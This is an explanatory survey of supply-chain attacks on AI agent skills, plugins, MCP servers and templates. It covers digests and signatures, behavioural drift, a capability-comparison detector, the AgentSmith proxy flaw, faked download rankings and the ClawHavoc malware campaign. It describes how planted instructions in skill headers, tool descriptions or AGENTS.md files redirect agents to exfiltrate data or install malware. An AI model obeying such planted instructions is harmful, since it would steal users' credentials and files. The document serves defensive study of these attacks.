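# Supply-chain compromise of AI agent templates, plugins and marketplaces: signing, verification and behavioural drift after deployment

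## What an agent is built from, and who can change it

A supply-chain compromise is an attack on a product through a part that its maker took from someone else. In ordinary software, that part is usually a package of reusable code downloaded from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). AI agents add new kinds of part, many of which consist mostly or wholly of written instructions. Almost anyone can publish these parts, and people import them from strangers much as they install apps.

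An AI agent is a large language model together with a program that lets it act. The model receives a request and chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again until the task is finished. The model's context is all the text it has available when it chooses (standing instructions, the user's request and the results so far). *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current coding agents on a developer's machine read and write files, run commands, fetch web pages, call remote services, install third-party extensions and keep notes that later sessions load again. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it was prompted by the user, a web page or a downloaded extension. Approval prompts and sandboxes (confined environments that limit which files and network addresses a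 program can reach) restrict that authority from outside, but the agent itself does not give text from strangers less authority than text from the user.

### The parts

A component is anything from a third party that an agent loads. The most complete kind is the agent template, a ready-made configuration that a user imports and runs. According to Langdock's *Agent Templates*, a template on its agent platform contains instructions, actions, capabilities and model settings, all editable after import. UiPath's *Using agent templates* explains that users download one file with the agent's definition and a second package with the automations that support it. Kore.ai's *Create from Marketplace* tells users to check an imported agent's profile, instructions, tools and model settings, which is a reasonable list of where a template can go wrong.

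A skill is a smaller component, a folder built around an instruction file called SKILL.md, which an agent loads when it needs it. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the file to open with a header containing a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The text after the header can take any form, and scripts, reference documents and other files are optional. In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill marketplace, for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Only 44.3% of the skills contained executable code, and the rest were entirely prose.

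In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can bundle skills, agent files, tool servers and hooks, which are commands that the program runs automatically at fixed moments, such as after every edit. The sample agent file in Anthropic's *Plugins reference* is close to a small agent template. It gives a name, a model, a limit on the number of turns and a list of forbidden tools, then describes the agent's role in prose. Claude Code does not let an agent file that arrives in a plugin set its own permission mode. Products use the word "plugin" differently. *@skills* (2026) compares three and finds that Claude Code puts skills inside plugins, OpenAI's Codex application lists skills beside plugins (though a plugin there may still contain skills), and the code editor Cursor treats skills and plugins as two of seven separate categories.

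An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets developers avoid writing a separate connection for every pairing of application and tool. The server describes each tool in a tool definition, which gives its name, a description and the input format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of get_weather, which has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and takes a city name or zip code as its only input. The model reads this text and can decide by itself when to call the tool. A server can run on the user's machine or on its operator's, and in the second case the user has no copy of the code.

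Both formats are now common. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that nine support skills and eight support MCP.

All of these components build on the same packages that other software uses. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 1.43 million public skills and found that 15.48% depended on software packages, 22.25% on external services and 8.92% on other skills. In the chains formed when skills depend on other skills, 71.87% of npm packages and 73.33% of PyPI packages came in through another skill and were not declared by the skill at the top. Someone who reads only the skill they are about to install will not see those packages.

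Most of an agent's components run with the user's permissions. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code documentation that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". The commands that a skill calls for also run with the user's privileges unless the user has set up a sandbox. A remote MCP server instead runs on its operator's machine and receives only what the agent sends it. A template on a hosted platform acts through the accounts and systems that the person importing it connects.

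### Metadata, code and instructions

A hypothetical invoice-reading skill has a short published specification, meaning what the component declares and documents about itself: it reads PDF files and sends them to one named text-recognition service. Jia and colleagues divide a skill into metadata, code and instructions. Here, the metadata are the name and description in the header. The code is a script that uploads a PDF and returns the recognised text, along with a package the script relies on to handle PDFs. The instructions are a page of English telling the agent to run the script whenever the user asks about an invoice, pick out the supplier, date and amount due, and query any total that does not match the lines above it.

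Metadata and code have close equivalents in any software package, but instructions that the running program follows do not. *SkillGate* (2026) argues that a code dependency executes only when something calls it, whereas a skill file shapes the agent's behaviour as soon as its text enters the context. This difference in timing is not quite so sharp, since many packages run a script at installation. But a page of instructions can also influence how the agent interprets the next request, which a package cannot do to its host.

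Li, Wu and colleagues argue that the deeper difference is the lack of any boundary between instructions and data. They contrast this with a well-written database query, which sends the command and the user's values through separate channels so that the database can never mistake a value for a command. With SKILL.md, the author's directions, the text of an invoice and the output of the script all reach the model as text, and the model processes them in the same way. The format also does nothing to make the instructions match the description above them, so a skill can do more than it declares. To check for this, a reviewer would need a statement of purpose far more precise than a description of 1,024 characters.

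A script that runs twice on the same machine with the same input will mostly do the same thing, but the effect of a written instruction depends on the model that interprets it. Researchers have reported that different models respond differently to identical hostile instructions in a skill. Two users can therefore have byte-for-byte identical copies of the invoice skill and get different behaviour from it.

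### From author to update

The invoice skill's author controls all three of its parts. So does anyone who steals the author's password or can write to the repository that holds the files. The maintainers of the PDF package can also change what the skill does, even if they have never heard of it.

Marketplaces often store no components themselves. Anthropic describes a marketplace for Claude Code as "a catalog, not a hosted store". It is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Whoever maintains the list can therefore change what users receive when they install a listed plugin, and so can whoever controls the repository it points to. Where a marketplace does store the files, its operator can alter them directly. A name alone is weak evidence of identity, because 58.73% of the skills that Jia and colleagues collected share their name with at least one other.

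The user approves an import after looking at a description and perhaps a list of contents. Anthropic explains that Claude Code then installs the plugin and any other plugins it declares as dependencies. If the invoice skill asks for a PDF package without fixing a version, the package registry supplies a recent one, so the publisher of that release also affects what the agent runs. Once installed, the files sit on the user's disk, where any program with the user's rights, including other components, can rewrite them. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the agent's program reads a skill's folder without comparing it to the version the user approved.

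Agents load skills in stages to save space in the context. Under the Agent Skills format, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, which takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It loads the full instructions only when it activates the skill, and the remaining files only when the task requires them. The invoice skill's description is therefore in the context even in a session about holiday plans. Text from other components shares that context and can change how the model applies the skill, so someone can interfere with the skill at this step without editing it. The operator of an MCP server has another way to interfere, because the agent's program requests tool definitions from the server and the protocol allows that list to change over time.

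While the skill runs, the agent sees the script's output but not its source code. The operator of the text-recognition service controls what the service returns. The supplier who wrote the invoice also contributes text, as would the owner of any web page the skill fetched. The model provider determines how the agent interprets the instructions.

An update is another chance to change an agent at every earlier step. In Claude Code, automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for community and third-party ones, and the next session loads the new version. By contrast, an imported template on Langdock is independent of the original and does not receive later changes automatically, so it misses both harmful revisions and fixes. Li, Wu and colleagues add that a user's approval of a skill is tied to the skill's identity rather than its particular content,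 so the approval carries over when the skill is revised.

### Digests, signatures and pins

Because so many people can change a component, an importer needs a way to check that it is still the same. One way is to compare its digest, a short value computed from a file's exact bytes, with the expected one. Moving one comma in SKILL.md gives a different digest, and with a sound algorithm nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches the old one. The check is only as reliable as the source of the expected digest. If an attacker can replace both the skill and the digest published beside it, the two will match and the check won't detect the change.

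A signature addresses that problem by tying a digest to a key. The publisher signs the digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved those bytes. The importer still has to decide whose keys to accept.

An importer uses a pin to fix the version or digest that an agent may load. A lockfile records the pins for a component and, ideally, for everything it depends on. Pinning a version is weaker than pinning a digest, because somebody may be able to attach a label such as "1.0" to different bytes. Li, Guo and colleagues report that authors on ClawHub publish their skills without lockfiles. For the invoice skill, a digest pin on the folder would lock SKILL.md and the script. It would lock the PDF package only if the lockfile also covered that package, and it could not lock the text-recognition service or the model.

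### Three causes of drift

Suppose a company records how the invoice skill behaves in March, when everyone believes it is sound. That record is a behavioural baseline. Any measurable change in the skill's behaviour by June is behavioural drift, whatever the cause.

One possible cause is tampering, meaning that someone has changed the skill so that it violates its published specification, for instance by sending a copy of each PDF to a second address. Either an outsider or the publisher could have made the change.

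The publisher can also change the agent innocently. For example, it might switch to a cheaper text-recognition service and forget to correct the description, or adopt a new release of the PDF package that returns some scanned pages blank. In a network log, the switch to a new service looks very much like the theft just described, because invoices are going to an address that is not listed in the specification.

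The remaining cause is a change in the model or its surroundings while the component stays the same. A newer model may respond to "query any total that does not match" by emailing the supplier, where the old one checked with the user. The model can change without a request from the user. The Anthropic reference lists an event that fires after a session's model changes, including changes that Claude Code makes on its own, such as restoring the model when a user resumes a session.

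What a skill can do depends just as much on the program that runs it. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API, the service through which developers call the model, but with full local privileges under Claude Code. The format also has an optional field, allowed-tools, where an author can list the tools a skill may use. Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. The specification labels the field experimental and leaves support to each implementation. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agent Skills* (2025), called the whole specification "quite heavily under-specified". A company that moves the invoice skill from one program to another may therefore change what the skill can do without editing its files.

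Digests can rule out some of these causes. If the digests of the skill and its packages still match the March record, neither tampering with those files nor a new release explains the drift. If they differ, the digests don't show whether an attacker or a careless maintainer made the change. If only a remote server has changed, all the local digests will match, even if somebody has tampered with the server.

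## How a tampered component makes an agent depart from its specification

The effect of tampering on an agent depends largely on where the change is made. An attacker who wants a company's invoices could change the invoice skill's description, its instructions, its script, a package it depends on, a network address or a page it fetches. These changes take effect at different times, and some are much harder to notice than others.

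### Descriptions and instructions

The description has the widest reach because it is in the context of every session and the model relies on it to decide when to use the skill. If someone changed the invoice skill's description to cover "any document that mentions money", the agent might start sending payslips and contracts to the text-recognition service, with no change to the script or the instructions. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the header can also contain direct orders to the agent, which take effect as soon as the skill is installed. A reviewer who studies the instructions and skims the header could easily miss them. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a real skill that was presented as a messaging tool but whose metadata file contained an order for the agent to use it for every question the user asked.

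Tool definitions on an MCP server have the same weakness. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that the input format can include a description of each field, which the model also reads. The protocol does not validate any of this text, so whoever controls the text can redirect an agent without changing the code.

Changed instructions take effect later, when the agent activates the skill. An attacker might need to add only one sentence, such as an instruction to save a copy of each invoice in a shared folder, because the model can do that with its ordinary tools. No program on the disk would contain the harmful step. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a longer-lasting attack, in which a skill writes new directions into files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Agents read these files at startup as standing guidance, so the directions also apply in sessions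 that never use the skill.

The effect of a bad instruction depends on the model. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched existing skills for contradictions between their documents, code and technical requirements, and confirmed 1,182 by hand in 575 skills. They then built 49 tasks, each around one contradiction, and ran three models with the original skill, with a repaired version and with no skill. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed after following the faulty material in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. Repairing the skill raised Haiku's average score by 0.136 points but DeepSeek's by only 0.023.

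The number of faults in a skill therefore poorly predicts what an agent will do with it. But deliberate tampering may be more dangerous than these figures suggest, because an attacker can write an instruction that fits the rest of the skill. A model may be less likely to work around such an instruction than around an obvious contradiction.

### Scripts and dependencies

A bundled script can take actions that don't appear in the model's context, because only the script's output is added to it. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a skill advertised as a GIF converter installed ransomware while returning output that looked like that of a successful conversion, so the agent had no reason to stop or warn the user.

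The model sees an MCP tool's description but not its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the example of a weather tool that also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and compared the descriptions with the code, using a checker built on a language model. The checker found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of servers had at least one such tool. About three quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's main function, and the most common kind was a described function that the code did not carry out. The rest were undeclared side effects like those of the weather tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

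If a skill doesn't fix the version of a package it depends on, a bad release of that package can reach the agent without anyone editing the skill. Pandey, Singh and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026). Of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency, 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version. In 75 skills, a dependency came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

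### Preset connections and fetched content

An agent template can expose its user through a single setting. In June 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw it called AgentSmith in LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. LangSmith included a public library of prompts and ready-made agents. Anyone who shared an agent there could configure it to reach its model through a proxy, an intermediate server that passes requests along. The feature was meant to let developers test prompts on any model with an OpenAI-compatible interface.

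The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could set an agent's proxy to their own server and then publish the agent. Everything a user sent to the agent would pass through that server, including prompts, uploaded documents, images and voice input. The traffic could also include the user's OpenAI API key, which the attacker could use to run up charges and perhaps reach data stored in the account. A company that cloned the agent into its own environment would copy the proxy setting too, so the leak would continue. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that the proxy could also alter the model's answers before they reached the user. The agent would then misbehave even though its instructions and tools were as published.

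Noma showed that the attack was possible, but neither Noma nor LangChain found evidence that anyone had used it. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. Noma reported it on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. LangChain also added a warning for users who try to clone an agent with a custom proxy, and a persistent banner on agents' description pages. LangChain said the flaw affected only public sharing, not private agents.

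OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a related flaw in the code library developers use to download shared LangSmith prompts into their own applications. A downloaded prompt could set the network address of a model, and older versions of the library treated a stranger's prompt the same as one from the developer's own organisation. The entry recommends treating prompts as "executable configuration". GitLab's advisory on the flaw, *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), is dated 13 May 2026. The remedy was stricter this time, as the library now refuses public prompts unless the developer switches on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". It does not apply this check to prompts from the developer's own organisation, so an attacker who takes over a team member's account could still plant a malicious prompt there.

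Custom addresses are a supported feature, and a company may have sound reasons to send its model traffic through a proxy. The warnings and the new default don't distinguish legitimate addresses from malicious ones, so someone still has to check that they recognise the address.

Some components depend on outside content from the start. A skill may direct the agent to fetch a page and follow it, or to download a program and run it. Whoever controls that content controls part of the skill, and can replace the content after the skill has been reviewed. A survey cited by Li, Wu and colleagues found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted external instructions, and that those skills had been installed 6.7 million times.

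### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

One way to look for tampering is to compare what a skill declares with what its files can do. Wu, Li and Liu of the security company Palo Alto Networks developed a method for this called behavioural integrity verification. It runs before installation and does not execute the skill. It uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities in seven categories: network, filesystem, process execution, environment, encoding, credentials and instruction-level threats. Typical entries are reading a project file, deleting a file and sending a web request.

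For each skill, the method builds two sets from this list. D contains the capabilities that the skill declares, and A contains those that it finds in the code and instructions. Subtracting one set from the other gives two kinds of deviation:

- A − D contains the undeclared capabilities, which the skill has but does not mention.
- D − A contains the unused declarations, which the skill mentions but does not have.

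Undeclared capabilities are the greater worry because the user never agreed to them, but unused declarations are also a risk. If users have accepted that a skill may write files and its current code never does, a later version can start writing files without declaring anything new.

The method extracts D by combining the results of a parser, which reads the structured fields in the header and any separate manifest files, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which reads the descriptive text. It extracts A by running a separate analyser for each programming language and having the model read the instructions. Instructions to the agent count towards A even if they appear in the header.

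The code analysis is most thorough for Python, where it traces data from a source, such as a file, through any transformation to a destination, such as a web request. For JavaScript, TypeScript and shell scripts, it only searches each file for known patterns, so it misses data that passes from one file to another. The model can also report capabilities that a skill does not have. To limit this, the method discards any capability reported without a matching quotation from the skill. This check removed 5.7% of the model's claims.

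### The invoice skill

Suppose the invoice skill's description mentions its script as well as the PDFs and the text-recognition service. D then contains three capabilities: reading project files, running a program and sending web requests. The code and instructions contain the same three, so A − D and D − A are both empty. If the publisher had forgotten to mention the script, running a program would count as undeclared, and the skill would deviate even though it is harmless.

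Now someone adds a few lines to the script to read all its environment variables. A program inherits these settings from the session that starts it, and they often include passwords and API keys. The analyser adds bulk environment access to A, but D stays the same, so A − D now contains only that capability. The reviewer gets the file and line number where the analyser found it.

A different attacker leaves the environment variables alone and has the script attach a customer list from the project folder to each upload. The script still reads a project file and sends a web request, both of which the skill declares. D and A are therefore identical, so the comparison finds nothing. Tracing the data does not help either, because the method records only that data moved from a file to the network, which was already true of the original skill.

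The comparison would also miss a script that sent a second copy of each invoice to the attacker's server. The description names one service, but the list of capabilities has no entry for contacting only that service. To catch either change, a defender would need to control which data leaves and where it goes.

### Results on 49,943 skills

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 49,943 skills from the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found 250,706 deviations, of which 135,187 were undeclared capabilities. By their main count, 80.0% of skills had at least one deviation. That count treats skills with the same name as one and excludes deviations that a clustering program could not group with similar ones. Counting every skill separately and including all deviations raises the figure to 91.0%.

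The rate is probably this high largely because authors declare so little. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%) listed any tools in the allowed-tools field, and 59% of those 770 understated what their files could do. The field cannot express access to environment variables or credentials, so an honest publisher who adds an environment read to the invoice skill can mention it only in free text.

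Authors also have little incentive to fill in the field. In Claude Code, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt, but leaving a tool out does not block it. Platforms for phone apps and browser extensions, by contrast, block whatever a developer has not requested, and earlier studies of them found that developers tend to request too much.

The rate also depends on what counts as a deviation. Fan and colleagues found at least one contradiction in about two thirds of the skills they studied, but they mostly ignored capabilities missing from the documentation because they considered these usually harmless. That choice makes sense in a study of reliability, but undocumented capabilities matter most in a search for tampering.

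Wu and colleagues labelled 163,754 deviations by probable intent. They used 15 rules for 45.9% of the deviations and Claude Opus 4.6 for the rest. The model examined each skill's deviations together so that it could recognise attacks that involved several steps. The labels attribute 81.1% of the deviations to oversights by developers and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The 81.1% includes 8,004 ambiguous deviations, and without them the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

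The larger share also includes most of the unused declarations, which the rules generally treat as harmless. Unused declarations make up about two fifths of the deviations that the clustering program could group. If the adversarial labels fall almost entirely on undeclared capabilities, roughly 31% of undeclared capabilities received one. That figure is more relevant than 18.9% to a user deciding whether to worry about an undeclared capability.

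Wu and colleagues also used the comparison to build a detector for malicious skills. A language model classifies each skill based on its contents and the extracted evidence. A fixed rule can overturn a "safe" verdict if the evidence points to a serious threat. In one real case, the model classified a skill containing a hidden remote-access program as safe, and the rule overturned that verdict.

They tested the detector on 906 skills. In the results below, recall is the share of malicious skills that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged skills that were malicious. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

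| Malicious skills in the test | Malicious | Sound | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in real use | 44 | 410 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Generated by inserting hostile lines | 160 | 42 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Generated from 50 base skills | 200 | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All | 404 | 502 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The overall F1 of 0.949 depends heavily on the 360 attacks that the researchers generated. The detector caught 28 of the 44 malicious skills from real use and missed more than a third. The same language model caught only 14 when it read the skills without the extracted evidence, so the comparison adds a good deal, although 44 is a small sample. The detector also wrongly flagged 11 of the 502 sound skills, or 2.2%. At that rate, it would flag about a thousand sound skills in a registry as large as OpenClaw's.

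### How far a model's labels can carry the result

A language model supplied many of the labels behind these figures, and the researchers checked some kinds of label much more carefully than others. For 150 deviations, two people, one of them a study author, independently judged whether the evidence showed that the skill had the capability in question. They did not see the classifier's output. Both reached a definite answer in 122 cases, and between 87.7% and 97.5% of those supported the claim. Two language models not used in the extraction reviewed a different sample and upheld 73.7% and 48.5% of the capabilities.

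These checks cover whether a capability is present but not the intent labels, so the 18.9% estimate has no measured error rate.

Some intent labels also follow directly from the rules. One rule labels any instruction-level capability as hijacking, so it is unsurprising that 96% of the undeclared capabilities in that category count as adversarial. Another rule labels access to sensitive environment variables, combined with outbound network access, as credential theft. The invoice skill could match this rule innocently. If the text-recognition service began to require an API key, the script would probably read the key from an environment variable and send it to the service. The method does not record destinations, so it cannot distinguish this script from one that steals the key by sending it elsewhere.

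The wording of a question can change a model's labels considerably. Shi and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 400 hand-labelled pairs of tool descriptions and code. When the prompt asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches, with 96% precision. When the prompt asked whether they were inconsistent, it found every mismatch, but precision fell to 79%. Shi and colleagues got the best results by asking both questions and having the model settle any disagreement, which found 97% of the mismatches with 96% precision. The validation by Wu and colleagues includes no comparable test of the intent labels.

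Repeating an identical scan can produce a different verdict. Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 scans and got the same verdict in 84% of them. Most of the changes affected skills already close to the threshold for suspicion.

The finding that malice is much rarer than undeclared capability is better supported than the exact split between them. Pandey and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, in which 5.4% of skills received a suspicious or malicious verdict. They also read in full 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts and found no missed threats. However, three of the five authors work for the company that makes the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. A registry could reasonably use labels like these to decide which skills a person should read first, but it would need someone to examine a skill before accusing its publisher of an attack.

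## How malicious components get listed and installed

A tampered component can do harm only after someone lists it where people look for components and a user or an agent picks it over the alternatives. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from skill marketplaces in the first half of 2026.

### Who may publish

In early February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish on ClawHub. The security company Snyk (2026) found no code signing or security review there. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skills.sh does not even require publishers to log in. It lists a skill once someone has downloaded it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting on, and later users fetch the files directly from GitHub. SkillsDirectory requires a GitHub login, moderates submissions and runs rule-based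 checks, but its tool also fetches files from GitHub. ClawHub stores and distributes the files itself.

Calling skills or plugins "curated" doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed them carefully. Snyk tested its scanner on 100 skills from Skills.sh that its announcement called the "curated top-100", but its *Technical Report* (2026) describes them as the 100 most used. Where a curated marketplace is only a list of repositories, its maintainer doesn't have to read the scripts or the packages they install.

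ClawHub has since tightened its rules so that uploads are no longer available to everyone immediately. According to OpenClaw's documentation, new plugin releases stay off the public installation pages until automated checks finish, though these checks may not catch every malicious release.

### Who owns a name

ClawHub ties a plugin's name to its publisher, so under OpenClaw's rules only the owner of the "openclaw" account can publish a plugin whose name begins with "@openclaw/". In other disputes, such as when a skill's name imitates somebody's project, the rightful owner has to file a claim. Staff may then transfer, rename or hide the listing, but OpenClaw doesn't guarantee a transfer. Users may install the imitation before the claim is resolved.

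Marketplaces that only link to GitHub are vulnerable when a developer renames an account. GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so the marketplace's link still works. But a stranger may be able to register the old account name and create a repository with the same name as the original, and the link then leads to the stranger's files. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads.

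Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories vulnerable to this kind of takeover, with 121 skills pointing to them. Among the skills with download figures, the median was 25 downloads and the highest was 2,032. The researchers registered the account names and kept them so that nobody else could use them. They recommended that marketplaces distribute the files directly, as ClawHub does. This removes the dependence on GitHub addresses, but if a marketplace lets others reuse the names of deleted skills, the problem can return, even for agents that have pinned a version.

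An attacker who takes over a publisher's account gains the publisher's name and reputation. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory both rely on GitHub logins, so anyone who controls a publisher's GitHub account can publish as that publisher. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's API returned the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, which the website didn't show. Attackers could use these addresses to phish for publishers' passwords.

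An attacker can avoid having to steal a password by registering a slight misspelling of a popular name and waiting for people to mistype or misread it. Language models have made a variant of this attack possible. A model writing a skill or an installation command sometimes invents a plausible package name, and if an attacker has registered that name, the command installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A registry can catch misspellings by comparing new names with existing ones, but an invented name may not resemble any of them.

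### What rankings and popularity show

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled ClawHub's search ranking with this formula:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The publisher writes the text used to calculate the first two terms. The logarithm makes early downloads raise the score far more than later ones. With natural logarithms, going from zero to 579 downloads (the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills) adds about 0.51 to the score, while the next 20,000 add only about 0.29. An attacker who can fake a few hundred downloads therefore gets most of the benefit.

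Saha and colleagues also tested how much text alone could raise a skill's ranking. They added a short passage to each of 100 real skills and left the code unchanged. With an average number of downloads, the altered skill outscored the original in 74% of cases. In a separate test that ranked skills only by similarity of meaning, altered skills reached the top ten 80% of the time, but each had only about 20 rivals, so chance would have put it there roughly half the time.

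Download counts have been easy to fake. When ClawHub was still called ClawdHub, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly raised the count of his own test skill to over 4,000. He told The Stack that the site had no rate limit and didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person. ClawHub later added both protections, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a counting function that anyone could call and that bypassed both. In March 2026, the company's researchers used it to push a test skill for Outlook to first place in its category. The skill ran about 3,900 times in six days, in over 50 cities, and each time it sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report. The experiment had no comparison skill with an honest count, so it doesn't show how many of those runs the ranking caused.

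Pandey and colleagues point out that skillsmp displays stars while ClawHub displays downloads, so nobody can compare popularity across the two. On GitHub, a star bookmarks a whole repository, which may contain dozens of skills, so a new skill in a well-known repository looks popular from its first day.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw became popular very quickly in January 2026 and changed its name twice, from ClawdBot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

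The attackers mostly chose names that people would search for. The security company Koi (2026) counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 17 skills for Google Workspace. Many names added a few random characters to an ordinary phrase, which let the attackers upload the same skill dozens of times. Only 29 skills used ClawHub's own name or a variation on it, so misspelling was a minor part of the campaign.

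The documentation looked professional and often ran to 500 lines or more. Its prerequisites section included an instruction to install a helper program before using the skill, and that program was malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The Windows version also recorded keystrokes. The method relied on users being accustomed to setting up extra software before an AI tool will run, and it did not require a flaw in OpenClaw.

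Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and validated every finding himself. Koi identified 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to the main campaign. Of the other six, two hid a backdoor inside working code, one posed as a weather tool and stole the agent's configuration file, and three offered a fake login program. Koi classed those three separately because the lure was different, but the login program's Mac version contacted the same server as the main campaign, so the same people may have been behind 338 of the 341.

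OpenSourceMalware investigated the campaign in parallel and found that hightower6eu's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, which put some of them among the most downloaded on the site. However, Li, Wu and colleagues report that the attackers inflated their download counts and ratings to appear above legitimate skills. The download counts are therefore a poor guide to the number of victims.

OpenClaw's maintainers announced on 3 February that they had removed the skills by hand. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they also added a way for users to report a skill. ClawHub then automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Antiy CERT judged this necessary but far from sufficient, and three hostile accounts could presumably use the rule to hide a legitimate skill. On 5 February, 60 malicious skills from one account were still available.

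ClawHub then began screening uploads with its own scanner, ClawScan, and with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that two skills published after these changes, on 17 May, used the same kind of fake prerequisite with a new server and different malware.

### Reconciling the ClawHavoc counts

Around 1 February, Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or 11.9%, were malicious. By 16 February, Koi had found 824, but the marketplace had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to 7.7% at most. The 824 is a running total, so it probably includes skills that ClawHub had already removed.

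Antiy CERT's figure of 1,184 is higher than Koi's, although it dates from 5 February, eleven days before Koi's update. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical archive, which also contained deleted packages. The two counts overlap, so adding them would count some packages twice.

Antiy gives no total for the archive, so any percentage is doubtful. *SkillGate* puts the 1,184 packages at roughly 20% of listed skills, which would imply a marketplace of about 5,900. Antiy found 3,498 skills on the site after the removals. Adding back the deleted malicious packages gives a total of about 4,600 and a share of roughly a quarter, but this total omits any legitimate skills that developers had deleted. Dividing 1,184 by Koi's 2,857 gives 41%, but this compares an archive with the skills listed on one day.

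### Wider surveys

Other researchers have found far lower rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills in seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and two authors confirmed 400 by hand. All seven registries, including those that scan their listings, contained malicious skills.

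| Study | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's archive, total unknown | 1,184 | Unknown |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and Skills.sh | 76 | About 1.9% |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 7.7% |
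| *MalSkills* | By March | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |

Differences in marketplace and date explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January and did not include ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc uploads peaked on the last day of that month. The two registries they studied find skills by crawling GitHub, so they list many that nobody submitted to a marketplace. ClawHub also grew so fast, from 18,412 skills by 9 March to about 64,000 in May, that percentages calculated for it soon went out of date.

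The rate also depends on the definition used. Snyk's audit found some security flaw in 1,467 skills (36.8%) and a critical issue in 534 (13.4%), but confirmed only 76 as malicious. The headline of Snyk's announcement refers to "1467 malicious payloads", but that total includes skills whose only flaw was a password left in the text. The count of 76 is too low, because Snyk's staff did not have time to review every skill the scanner had flagged. This probably explains why they confirmed so many fewer than Koi had on the same marketplace a few days before.

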